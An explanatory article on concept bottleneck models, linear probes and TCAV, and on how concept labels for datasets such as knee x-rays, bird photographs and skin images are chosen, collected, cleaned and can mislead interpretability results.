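# Concept-based models and the labelled data behind their concepts

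## What a concept-based model is and what concept labels do in it

A concept-based model is a neural network in which some of the internal numbers represent properties that people can name and check. It usually computes its answer from those properties. Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis in roughly this way. They look at an x-ray for bone spurs, a narrowed gap between the thigh bone and the shin bone, and hardened bone at the joint, then use these findings to grade the severity. An ordinary network predicts the grade directly from the pixels. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built networks that first predict the findings from the pixels, then predict the grade from the findings.

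The data consisted of 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit, from 4,172 patients. The grade ranged from 0 to 3, and the model used ten findings: bone spurs in four places, hardened bone in the same four places, and narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides.

Each of these findings is a *concept*, a property of the input that people can name and check. A *concept label* is the value recorded for one concept on one training example, such as a 2 for bone spurs on the inner edge of one particular shin bone. The severity grade is the *target*, the final answer, and its recorded values do not count as concept labels. The distinction between a concept and its label matters because much of the trouble with these models comes from training on labels, which can be few, wrong or lopsided.

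A training example is a triple (x, c, y), where x is the image, c = (c₁, …, cₖ) holds its k concept labels and y is the target. A network's *representation* of x consists of the numbers it computes internally from x. A *concept detector* g maps the image to k predicted concept values, ĉ = g(x), and a *target predictor* f maps those values to a predicted target ŷ, so the whole model is ŷ = f(g(x)). In a *concept bottleneck model*, or CBM, f receives only ĉ. Nobody has to supply c when the model is in use, because g estimates it from x.

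### A model small enough to work by hand

Take three concepts, each scored from 0 (absent) to 1 (clearly present), and suppose that training has produced this linear target predictor for severity:

ŷ = 0.1 + 0.9 ĉ₁ + 1.2 ĉ₂ + 0.6 ĉ₃

For one x-ray the detector puts out 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1.

| Concept | Detector's value | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bone spur | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
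| Narrowed joint space | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.96 |
| Hardened bone | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 |

With the constant 0.1, the contributions add up to 1.93, so the model reports grade 2. The last column explains the grade, which depends on the narrowed joint space and the spur, and hardly at all on hardened bone. If a radiologist sees in the image that the supposed spur is an artefact, she can set ĉ₁ to 0, leave the other concept values unchanged and recompute the score as 0.1 + 0 + 0.96 + 0.06 = 1.12, which is grade 1. This kind of correction is called a *concept intervention*. It also shows her that the model's original grade of 2 depended on the spur.

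*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on CBMs, reports that linear target predictors are by far the most common kind. Koh and colleagues used a linear predictor for their second task, identifying birds, but a small three-layer network for the knees. With such a network, the concepts' contributions no longer simply add, because the effect of a spur may depend on the joint space. Changing one concept's value and recomputing the prediction still works.

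The arithmetic describes how the model grades a knee, though, not what causes the arthritis. Koh and colleagues give the hypothetical example of swelling that accompanies arthritis but doesn't cause it. A model could put a large weight on swelling, and correcting a wrong swelling value could improve its grades, even though producing or removing swelling in the patient would not change the arthritis.

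The table also doesn't show where the 0.9 for "bone spur" came from. The detector is still a deep network, and the step from pixels to findings is as opaque as before.

### Where the names come from

An ordinary network has plenty of internal numbers too. As a control, Koh and colleagues trained a network with the same narrow layer, one unit per concept, on the target alone. Nothing in that training gives any particular unit the job of tracking bone spurs. A line of algebra makes the point. Let z be the output of the layer and let the next step multiply it by a matrix W. For any invertible matrix A, replacing z with Az and W with WA⁻¹ leaves every prediction unchanged, since WA⁻¹Az = Wz, yet each unit is now a blend of the old ones. Target labels alone cannot favour one arrangement over the other. (The training procedure might, but then for reasons that have nothing to do with radiology.)

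Concept labels assign each concept to a particular unit by adding a term to the training loss for each concept j. The term sums the mismatch between gⱼ(x) and cⱼ over the training examples, so swapping or blending two units increases it. In the diagrams of *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a CBM differs from an ordinary network only by an arrow from each unit to a prediction of its own concept. A concept can also be assigned to a direction in the representation, meaning a weighted combination of units. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes a module that whitens the representation, which makes its components uncorrelated. Rotating a whitened representation keeps them uncorrelated, so the module can then rotate it to align the axes with known concepts.

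In late 2026, researchers began to dispute how often the individual units, or neurons, of ordinary networks lack a nameable meaning. The older view was that a single neuron often mixes unrelated things. A well-known example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that this evidence was misread and that most neurons can be interpreted as they are. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a language model's neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. By contrast, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured 23 open models and found that larger ones need more neurons per token to keep their predictions nearly intact. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times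 as many as the smallest.

Even if Cammarata is right, the names still come after training and describe whatever the network learned, which may not include the findings a radiologist wants. Labels also seem to improve accuracy. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons picked without labelled examples detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels.

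Knab and colleagues divide the work of supplying concepts into two parts. Semantics covers which concepts the model should use and what they mean, and grounding links each concept to patterns in the input. A table of concept labels provides both, since its column headings specify the concepts and their meanings, and its entries link them to images.

The entries do this only for the images in the table. The loss depends on g only through its outputs on the labelled examples, so two detectors that agree on all of those have the same loss, even when one responds to the concept and the other to something that happens to accompany it. Knab and colleagues give the example of "outdoors" and grass. Outdoor photographs often contain grass, so a detector that responds to grass can match the labels well. It would presumably fail on a photograph of a desert. Adding a thousand photographs of lawns, all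 correctly labelled "outdoors", would not fix this, but adding a few of deserts and indoor gardens might.

### Two accuracies, and whether the concepts suffice

*Concept accuracy* is how often g(x) matches the concept labels, and *task accuracy* is how often f(g(x)) matches the target. The two can differ widely. The bird task of Koh and colleagues has 11,788 photographs, 200 species and 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Their most accurate CBM got 3.1% of the attributes wrong, and got the species wrong in 19.9% of photographs. Over 112 attributes, a 3.1% error rate comes to three or four mistakes per photograph on average. The attributes are also absent about nine times in ten, so a detector that marked every attribute absent would score around 90% on concept accuracy.

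High concept accuracy is imperfect evidence that a detector has found its concept. Koh and colleagues note in a footnote that the held-out images can be skewed in the same way as the training images, in which case a detector that relies on a spurious correlation still scores well. For example, the grass detector would pass any test made up only of images of lawns and living rooms.

Even a perfect detector may not be enough, because the concepts may leave out information relevant to the target. Concepts are *complete* when the target is independent of the input given the concepts, written y ⊥ x | c. This means that someone who knows the true concept values could not improve their guess about the target by also seeing the image. Completeness depends on the chosen concepts and the task, so training a model does not change it. Three yes-or-no concepts allow only eight combinations, so the model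 can give at most eight different answers, whatever f is. In the knee data, radiologists had also recorded cysts, which Koh and colleagues dropped because they were so rare. Two knees that differ in a cyst but agree on all ten remaining findings should get the same grade from the model, and if cysts affect the radiologists' grades, one of the model's grades will be off.

In practice, a model with incomplete concepts may lose accuracy, or the missing information may still pass through in the exact decimal values of ĉ, which is called leakage.

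### Building concepts in and reading them out

A CBM represents concepts explicitly in an intermediate layer, so that the predicted concepts influence its answer. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such models from post-hoc methods, which look for concepts in a network that has already been trained. Post-hoc methods can use the same concept labels, so the labels alone do not make a model a CBM. For example, the labels can be used to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a concept from the network's representation. The network itself learned its task without the labels and may never have formed the concept.

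Koh and colleagues also trained a network that falls between an ordinary network and a CBM. It predicts both the concepts and the target from a shared representation, with no path from the predicted concepts to the target. On the birds, it made fewer species errors (16.2%) than an ordinary network (17.5%) or any of their CBMs, so concept labels can help as an extra training signal even without a bottleneck. But if a user of this network changes "black wing" to "red wing", the predicted species doesn't change. The hand-worked explanation above depends on computing the answer from the concepts, and the labels only let us say what the concept values are supposed to mean.

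### From face attributes to bottleneck models

The idea of a concept-based model is older than the name. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) wanted to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They trained 65 classifiers for describable attributes, such as "eyeglasses", "double chin" and "wavy hair", ran them on both faces and gave the two lists of scores to a final classifier. Each attribute needed at least 500 positive and 500 negative examples, and they called this labelling the main bottleneck in training. They paid online workers to do it, kept a label only if three people agreed, and collected over 125,000 confirmed labels in a month for less than $5,000. The accuracy of the attribute classifiers ranged from 64% for wavy hair to over 95% for smiling.

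On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard benchmark, the attributes alone gave 83.62% accuracy. Kumar and colleagues also built "simile" classifiers, which score how much a part of a face resembles the same part of a reference person's face and need no attribute labels. These reached 84.14%, a difference within the spread of the results. Combining the two gave 85.29%, the best result at the time. In a side experiment, people judged the same pairs with the faces blacked out and were still right 94.27% of the time, using hair, clothes and background. Because a model could also use these features, Kumar and colleagues masked out everything but the face in their own system.

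*Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) used attributes to recognise animals that appear in no training picture, which an ordinary classifier cannot do. The method trains attribute detectors on other animals, then recognises the new one from a description in terms of the same attributes. Labelling took less work because the labels described species rather than individual photographs. ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* lists 30,475 images of 50 animal classes, with 85 attribute values per class. That is 4,250 values in total, compared with about 2.6 million if every image had been labelled separately.

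End-to-end networks then became more accurate. In *DeepFace*, Taigman, Yang and colleagues (2014) trained a nine-layer network on four million face images labelled only with the person's identity. It reached 97.35% on the benchmark where attributes and similes had reached 85.29%. The systems differed in much besides the use of attributes, above all in the amount of data, so the gap does not measure how much accuracy is lost by using named concepts. But it helped create the impression that one has to choose between accuracy and named concepts, and concept bottlenecks remained in use mostly in settings with very few training examples.

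The 2020 paper by Koh and colleagues went against that impression. Their method turns any end-to-end network into a CBM by resizing one layer to have a unit per concept and adding the concept loss. On the knee data, the best CBMs had a slightly lower root mean square error than the ordinary network (0.418 grades against 0.441); on the bird data, they were somewhat worse. These results were close enough to bring the idea back. Of the papers that Knab and colleagues surveyed, 2 date from 2020, 2 from 2021, 6 from 2022, 11 from 2023, 33 from 2024, and 50 from 2025. More than 80% of them deal only with images. The early papers mostly assumed a fully labelled dataset, which Knab and colleagues note is rarely available in practice. Many of the recent ones use language models and vision-language models to list the concepts, detect them, or both.

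## Reading named concepts out of a network that is already trained

Anyone who wants named concepts from a neural network has to choose between training a new network on them and looking for them in an existing one. Poeta and colleagues offer a decision chart whose first question is whether the builder can modify the model. Often the answer is no. A hospital that has bought a finished x-ray grader can't retrain it, and a company may not want to risk the accuracy of a network that works. They can leave the network as it is and train a probe on its internal numbers. The concept labels can then come from a different dataset than the one the network learned from, and adding a concept only takes a new set of examples. The main drawback, according to Poeta and colleagues, is that nothing guarantees that the network uses the concepts. (Other methods convert a trained network into a bottleneck model,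 so that its answers do depend on the concepts.)

### Fitting a probe

Take an image classifier and the concept "striped". Fitting a linear probe involves four steps:

1. Collect positive examples, which show stripes, and negative examples, which don't.
2. Run each image through the network and record the activations of one layer, meaning the numbers that its m units put out. They form a vector a. The network's weights stay fixed.
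3. Fit a linear classifier to these vectors. It has one weight per unit, collected in a vector w, and a constant b, and it classifies an image as striped if w · a + b > 0.
4. Measure its accuracy on labelled images that played no part in the fitting.

The last step matters because a linear classifier with m weights and a constant can split m + 1 examples into any two groups, barring accidental alignments. On a layer with 512 units, it can perfectly fit the labels of thirty striped and thirty plain images, even if those labels are shuffled first. A perfect score on the fitted examples is therefore not very informative unless there are many more examples than units.

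### Concept activation vectors and TCAV

A probe's accuracy measures how well stripes can be read from a layer, but not whether stripes matter when the network answers "zebra". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) turned the probe into a test of whether they matter. The points where w · a + b = 0 form the classifier's boundary, and w is perpendicular to it. Scaling w to length 1 gives the *concept activation vector* (CAV), v. Moving the activations along v raises the probe's score for "striped" faster than moving them in any other direction.

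The rest of the network turns the activations into a score hₖ(a) for each class k. The sensitivity of class k to the concept, on one image, is the directional derivative

S = lim (ε → 0) [hₖ(a + εv) − hₖ(a)] / ε = ∇hₖ(a) · v.

This is the rate at which the class score rises as the activations move along v. Suppose the layer has only two units and v = (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient ∇hₖ for one zebra photograph is (2, −1), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. For another photograph the gradient might be (1, −1), which gives S = −0.2. The *TCAV score* (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of the class's images with a positive S. If 80 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive S, the score is 0.8. Only the sign of S counts, so a network that depends heavily on stripes and one that barely responds to them can both score 1.

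Any two sets of images produce some vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the classifier many times, typically 500, each time against a new random batch of negatives. They then use a t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5, the value expected for a direction with no stable relation to the class. In one layer of GoogLeNet, a widely used image classification network, a high score for "dotted" in the zebra class failed this test and was discarded.

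The procedure needs few concept labels. Someone has to choose the positive examples, but the negatives are random images, and the zebra photographs need only their class label. For the class "dumbbell", 30 pictures per concept from an image search were enough to show that "arms" mattered more than the other concepts tried. But the 500 runs all use the same positives, so if every striped photograph happens to contain grass, all 500 vectors will point partly towards grass, and the t-test won't detect this.

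To check TCAV scores against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed on each image, varying how often the caption was right. They tested the networks on images without captions to see how much each had relied on the picture. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely tracked that reliance. This was a mild test, though, because pictures and captions are easy to tell apart. TCAV also helped to explain an error in a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and aneurysms typical of grade 2 had a fairly high TCAV score for grade 1.

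### Probes against bottlenecks

Koh and colleagues compared the two routes on their knees and birds, fitting linear probes to the ordinary networks.

| Measure | Probe on ordinary network | Bottleneck model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Birds: share of attributes wrong | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Birds: F1 score | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Knees: root mean square error | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Knees: correlation with true values | 0.72 | 0.84 |

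The F1 score doesn't count attributes correctly marked absent, so the rarity of most attributes can't inflate it. For the knees, Koh and colleagues had rescaled each finding to a standard deviation of 1, so guessing the average every time would give an error of about 1. The probes did much better than that, although the network had been trained without labels for findings such as bone spurs, but the bottleneck models did better still. In a bottleneck model, training on concept labels can change the whole detector, whereas a probe can only reweight what a layer already contains. Part of the gap on the birds may come from the choice of layer, since Koh and colleagues probed only one layer there, whereas on the knees they tried many and reported the best.

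This favours a bottleneck for a builder who has concept labels for the task and is free to retrain. However, if a linear probe performs poorly, that doesn't prove the network lacks the concept, because the information may be there in a form that no weighted sum of units can recover.

### Why a readable concept may go unused

Koh and colleagues call accurate probes necessary but not sufficient for explaining a network. Researchers can find a direction that predicts "narrow joint space" without knowing how to change the activations so that only this concept changes. Without that knowledge, it is hard to test whether the concept affects the grade.

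A made-up skin-cancer classifier shows how a probe can mislead. One unit, a₁, responds to the shape of a mole, and another, a₂, responds to the dark rim that some microscopes leave on a photograph. The melanoma score is 3a₁, so the rim has no effect on it. A probe can still use a₂ to detect the rim perfectly. If the probe's vector v is (0, 1), the TCAV sensitivity S is 3 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, which is correct. But if most of the example images with a rim are also melanomas, the probe will usually put some weight on both units, and v might be (0.6, 0.8). S is then 1.8 on every image, so the rim gets the highest possible TCAV score even though it has no effect on the melanoma score.

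Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, ran an experiment of this kind on real skin images. They trained a classifier on images without a microscope artefact, so the network could not have learned to rely on it and the correct score for the artefact was always zero. They then examined the classifier with sets of images in which they had pasted the artefact onto more and more of the melanomas. As the correlation between artefact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the probe's score for the artefact rose too, to as much as 12% of the total over all concepts. The scores from two kinds of CAV stayed high and drifted.

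Their alternative, ICON, divides the variation in a layer's activations among all the concepts and the outcome at once, and assigns any shared part to the strongest contributor. It assigned the artefact less than 1% in the last two layers. In the clean network, it also showed the artefact present in the early layers, where it is part of the picture, and disappearing in later ones. ICON needs labels for all the candidate concepts on the same images, though in simulations its error levelled off at about 250 images. The simulated errors were still sizeable, at 0.22 to 0.34 in the inner layers on a scale where 1 is complete disagreement, compared with 0.39 to 0.52 for the best alternative. Since shared variation goes to the strongest contributor, ICON could presumably understate a concept that the network uses if a correlated one contributes more.

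### How the example images change the explanation

The choice of examples matters even without a planted artefact. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call a CAV entangled when it also separates images with and without some other concept, so that a vector named "striped" could equally be named "red". In a melanoma task, they found that changing the negative examples could substantially change what a vector meant. Vectors can also depend on where the concept appears in the image, and vectors from different layers affect the output differently. They advise computing vectors for several layers and checking how similar the vectors for related concepts are.

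*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) measures how far an explanation depends on the dataset used to produce it. The researchers explained one network, which recognises 365 kinds of scene, twice with the same methods, using concept labels first from ADE20k (19,733 images) and then from Pascal (10,103 images). The top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. A method that names individual neurons gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names depending on the dataset. It named one neuron "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

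Ramaswamy and colleagues also fitted CAVs for 32 concepts on each dataset. The classifiers worked reasonably well, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The two vectors may still measure the same thing, since they can differ mainly along directions in which the activations hardly vary. But TCAV multiplies the vector by a gradient, and two perpendicular vectors can easily give results with opposite signs. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the vectors differ because the datasets' contents do. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. They recommend using examples that resemble the network's training data, but admit that few large datasets have concept labels.

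The concepts are also often harder to learn than the classes they explain. Explaining "bathroom" in terms of toilets and showers suggests that the network detects these objects first. Ramaswamy and colleagues scored concepts and classes with normalised average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks images with the concept or class above those without it, adjusted for how common it is. In the scene data, the median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. In the bird data, it was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and its five main concepts ranged from 39.9% for toilets down to 9.6% for screen doors, so it seems unlikely that the network recognises bathrooms by detecting screen doors.

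The comparison favours the classes, because their scores come from fully trained networks, while the concept scores come from linear classifiers on the features of a network trained for general object recognition. Switching to features from a scene network made no significant difference for the scene concepts. But Koh and colleagues trained the whole network on the bird attributes, and their bottleneck detectors did well. So the bird figures probably show what is hard to read from ready-made features, which are what anyone using a probe has to work with.

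People also have trouble with the concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 online workers to mark which concepts were present in an image, then guess which of four classes the network had predicted. Given 8 concepts to check, they found 71.7% of those present and took a median of 17.4 seconds per image. Given 32, they found 56.8% and took 46.2 seconds. With 8 concepts, they guessed the network's answer 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for people who saw only example images of each class, a small difference given how much individuals varied. Offered explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32, and the researchers recommend a limit of 32. That number depends partly on the sizes offered, and results from online workers checking lists of furniture may not carry over to a radiologist checking ten familiar findings, but the bird model's 112 attributes are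 well over the limit.

### Probes in language models

The procedure is the same for a language model, except that the inputs are sentences instead of images. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, used 2,000 sentences from company reports and news articles for each of three concepts: environmental, social and governance content. Three experts had labelled each sentence. Hazenoot and colleagues put the sentences into a prompt about the concept and ran them through four open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. They then fitted a linear probe to nearly every layer and combined the layers' scores with another linear classifier. The table gives the accuracy on 500 held-out sentences, averaged over the four models, and, for comparison, the accuracy of answering "no" to all 2,000 sentences.

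| Concept | Always "no" | 100 labels | 250 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Environmental | 67% | 91% | 93% | 94% | 94% |
| Social | 60% | 86% | 88% | 89% | 90% |
| Governance | 73% | 81% | 84% | 85% | 87% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first hundred labels, except for governance. Only 27% of the governance sentences are positive, so a hundred labels contain about 27 examples of the concept. The experts also agreed least often on governance.

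With 1,000 labels, the probes beat the models' own yes-or-no answers in all twelve combinations of model and concept, by 6.1 percentage points on average. They also beat concept vectors from the Recursive Feature Machine, a more elaborate algorithm that fits a non-linear predictor and extracts the directions to which its output is most sensitive. In seven of the twelve combinations, a probe trained on 100 labels matched the strongest of these vectors trained on 1,000.

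These accuracies are weaker evidence of whether the probe has found the concept. On governance, a simple classifier that weighs words and word pairs reached 85.6%, against 86.4% for the best probe in the same test, so the probe may have been detecting little more than vocabulary. On the environmental and social sentences, the best probes led by about six points. Rewording the prompt also changed the accuracy of governance probes that read only its last token. Across seven versions, their accuracy varied by 3 to 5 points, at least as much as the gain from increasing the number of labels from 250 to 1,000.

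Other work has found language-model probes that learned something other than the intended concept. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that researchers trained probes to detect whether a statement is true, and others then found that such probes failed on negated statements. A probe for truth should give opposite answers for a sentence and its negation. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for language proficiency did not generalize to other collections of learners' texts, probably because they had learned to detect the language and the topic.

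A probe may also memorise words, and a held-out test may not reveal this if it contains the same words as the training data. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a standard check called a control task. The researcher gives every word a random label, the same at each occurrence, and trains a second probe on those labels. If the second probe is about as accurate as the first, the first probe's accuracy is poor evidence of a concept.

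Even a probe that passes may read something that the model doesn't use. For this reason, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that probing alone doesn't explain how a model works. Researchers can check whether the model uses what a probe reads by removing or changing parts of the activations and watching the output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which components of a language model feed a probe's score and which feed the model's output. Removing the components that fed only the probe made its score collapse, but changed the output 0% of the time in three of the four cases tested and 25% in the fourth. Removing those that fed only the output changed the output every time and hardly affected the probe. Some components fed both, and removing these changed the output in 17% to 78% of trials, so what the probe read was at least partly related to the model's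 behaviour.

A probe's accuracy doesn't predict whether changing the activations it reads will have the intended effect on the model's output. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), probes for spatial information were at least 99.9% accurate at every layer of Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, two models trained on both images and text. Changing the activations along a single direction had the intended effect in Chameleon-7B, but in BAGEL it did not, even when sixteen directions were changed together.

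## Choosing the concepts and collecting their labels

A probe can be trained with only a few dozen example images, but a bottleneck model trained in the usual way needs a label for every concept on every training example. Someone has to choose the concepts and provide the labels, and the model learns from whatever labels they provide.

### Which concepts

Some fields, such as knee radiology, already have a standard list of concepts. Where there is none, a builder can ask people to suggest them. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which crowdworkers compared pairs of examples and named the differences, for tasks such as recognising a painter or spotting dishonest reviews. More recently, builders have also used language models to write the list.

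Knab and colleagues want a concept list to be sufficient for the task but small enough for people to inspect. A list that is too short limits task accuracy. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, trained models on a version of CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, with 256 classes but only six yes-or-no concepts. Given only a yes or no for each concept, a predictor can output at most 64 of the 256 classes. Their CBM classified 28.3% of the faces correctly, although its concept detectors did fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.87. (The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random image with the concept above a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) A concept embedding model, which passes on several numbers per concept instead of one, reached 35.1%, presumably because the extra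 numbers carry information that the six concepts leave out.

When concepts are missing, corrections can also make a model less accurate. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) trained a CBM to count the ones in a row of handwritten digits and withheld half of the concepts. Replacing the model's predicted concept values with values supplied from outside made its counts less accurate.

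A longer list has drawbacks beyond the extra labelling. Koh and colleagues dropped every finding that was absent from at least 95% of the knee training data, which removed eight of the 18, including cysts. There were too few positive examples to learn these findings, and including them made the predicted grades worse.

### Fine or coarse, graded or yes-or-no

A concept can be coarse, such as a "pointed" beak, or fine, such as a "dagger-shaped" or "needle-shaped" one. Fine concepts keep differences that may matter for the target, and a builder can merge them later, whereas splitting a coarse concept means labelling the images again. But each fine concept has fewer positive examples, annotators confuse similar concepts more often, and the list may not cover every variant. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) found that a CBM sorted pictures of made-up robots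 correctly 84.5% of the time with a single concept for whether the feet were pointy or flat, but 77.6% of the time with one concept for each of the six foot shapes in the training data. The test pictures included robots with four other foot shapes, for which all six concepts were false.

Concepts can also be graded. Grades suit the knee findings because severe narrowing is stronger evidence of arthritis than slight narrowing. A yes-or-no label is quicker to give and to check, but the annotator has to choose a cutoff on a continuum. Grades can also contain information that isn't in the image. Some knee findings have values such as 1.2 or 1.4, where the decimals record how the same knee changed between visits, so a knee at 1.2 is not necessarily worse than another patient's knee at 1.0. No detector could work out the decimals from a single x-ray, so Koh and colleagues cut them off.

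### Who labels, and how many judgements it takes

Labelling m concepts on n examples takes m × n judgements, or more if several people check each one.

| Labelling scheme | Calculation | Judgements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knees, every finding on every image | 36,369 × 10 | 363,690 |
| Birds, every attribute on every photograph | 11,788 × 312 | 3,677,856 |
| Birds, only the 112 attributes in common use | 11,788 × 112 | 1,320,256 |
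| Birds, one multiple-choice question per group of attributes | 11,788 × 28 | 330,064 |
| Birds, every attribute once per species | 200 × 312 | 62,400 |

At five seconds per judgement (a guess), the full bird table would take about 5,100 hours and the knee table about 500, though the knee table would take radiologists' time. Asking about groups saves time because "What colour is the wing?" replaces a separate question for each colour. Labelling whole species saves the most time. A builder can also save time by using work that experts are already doing. Koh and colleagues point out that a doctor who already has to look at an x-ray may need little extra time to note down the findings.

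To save effort, the knee study's radiologists assessed most findings only in participants who had at least grade 2 arthritis, on the original scale of 0 to 4, in either knee at any visit. Koh and colleagues filled in zeros for everyone else, since they seemed healthy. This was a reasonable guess, but it made most grade 0 knees look the same as grade 1 knees in the concept table, so they merged the two grades.

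Experts cost more than crowdworkers, so projects tend to use them sparingly. In the knee study, two radiologists read each x-ray for the overall grade and for joint space, and a third settled certain kinds of disagreement. A single radiologist read the other eight findings. The target therefore got more careful labelling than most of the concepts. In the bird dataset, each label came from a single online worker with no expertise in birds.

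### From 312 noisy attributes to 112 clean ones

Koh and colleagues cleaned the bird labels in two steps. First, they took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", they gave it to every crow photograph, and otherwise they removed it from all of them. Second, they kept only the attributes that were present in at least ten species after the vote, which left 112 of the 312.

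Voting is very good at removing careless mistakes. Suppose a species has 59 photographs, about the average, all showing black wings, and each worker has a 20% chance of labelling the wing colour incorrectly. About 12 labels will be wrong, but the vote gives the wrong answer only if at least 30 are, and the probability of that is below one in a million.

This calculation assumes that the workers err independently, which they don't when two attributes are hard to tell apart. Koh and colleagues mention bellies that some workers called red and others rufous, a reddish brown. If 45% of the labels for a species include "rufous" and 40% include "red", neither passes the vote, so the species is labelled with neither colour.

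The vote also erases differences between birds of the same species. In many species, males and females differ in colour, as do young and adult birds. If most photographs of a species show red males, the brown females get the label "red" too. A bird whose tail is hidden behind a branch still gets the label for its species' tail pattern, which trains the detector to predict features that aren't visible in the photograph. Koh and colleagues acknowledge these exceptions but consider the approximation mostly true for this dataset.

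With class-level labels, the target determines every concept label. A detector could recognise the species from anything in the picture, look up its attributes and match every training label without using the part of the picture that shows the wing. Labels for individual examples make this shortcut less reliable, because two knees with the same grade can have different findings. Class-level labels are still sensible when the members of a class are alike, or when the budget allows nothing else.

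The second step also has a drawback, because it removes an attribute found in only five species even though that attribute would be very useful for identifying them. When Collins and colleagues had people describe some of the photographs again, those people often considered the dropped attributes likely to be present.

### The datasets that researchers use

These details matter beyond one paper because much of the research uses the same photographs. Skirzyński and colleagues counted the datasets used in 123 papers on concept bottleneck models published since 2020. The table lists the ten most common. "Noisy" means that the labels contain annotators' errors or doubts, and "missing" means that some values were never recorded.

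| Dataset | Task | Examples | Concepts | Papers | Problems with the concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUB-200 | Bird species | 11,788 | 312 | 72 | Noisy, missing, subjective |
| AwA2 | Animal species | 37,322 | 85 | 22 | Noisy, missing |
| CelebA | Facial attributes | 202,599 | 40 | 21 | Noisy, subjective |
| SkinCon | Type of skin lesion | 3,230 | 48 | 15 | Noisy, subjective |
| Derm7pt | Melanoma | 2,022 | 7 | 10 | Subjective |
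| CheXpert | Chest abnormalities | 224,316 | 14 | 7 | Noisy, missing, subjective |
| OAI | Knee arthritis | 36,369 | 10 | 6 | Missing (noise not checked) |
| PH2 | Melanoma | 200 | 7 | 4 | Subjective |
| CEBaB | Restaurant ratings | 15,089 | 4 | 4 | Noisy, missing, subjective |
| DTD | Material textures | 5,640 | 47 | 4 | Subjective |

Well over half of the papers use the bird dataset, and all ten datasets have problems. Researchers did not originally design them for training concept models, so when a model does badly on one, it is hard to tell whether the architecture or the labels caused it. Skirzyński and colleagues also object that on five of the ten, including the three most popular, correcting a concept has no clear practical purpose.

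A missing value in the bird data may mean that the body part isn't visible, while one in CheXpert may mean that the finding wasn't mentioned. Entering a zero, as in the knee data, treats the concept as absent. The alternative, which Skirzyński and colleagues use by default in their own benchmarks, is to leave the cell out of the training loss so that the detector learns nothing from it.

### Annotators who aren't sure

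Annotators may have to label the colour of a bird's back even when they can't see it. The original bird annotators could add marks such as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", but it is unclear what probability "probably" stands for, or whether a worker who chose it for a beak's shape was torn between two shapes or unsure about all of them. Collins and colleagues tried several readings of the same marks when correcting concepts in trained models, and the choice sometimes changed task accuracy dramatically.

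They then asked 89 online workers for probabilities directly. Each worker described two photographs on all 28 groups of attributes, which gave 4,984 answers. For each group, the workers picked the plausible options and dragged a bar to show how likely each one was. Most workers' probabilities were reasonably accurate, although the many easy zeros, such as purple for most birds, inflate this accuracy. On average, they set small probabilities too low and large ones too high. The value 50 was also suspiciously common, probably because the bars started there. Workers had little doubt about eye colour but a lot about the colour of the upper parts. Answers like these also take much longer to collect than a yes or no.

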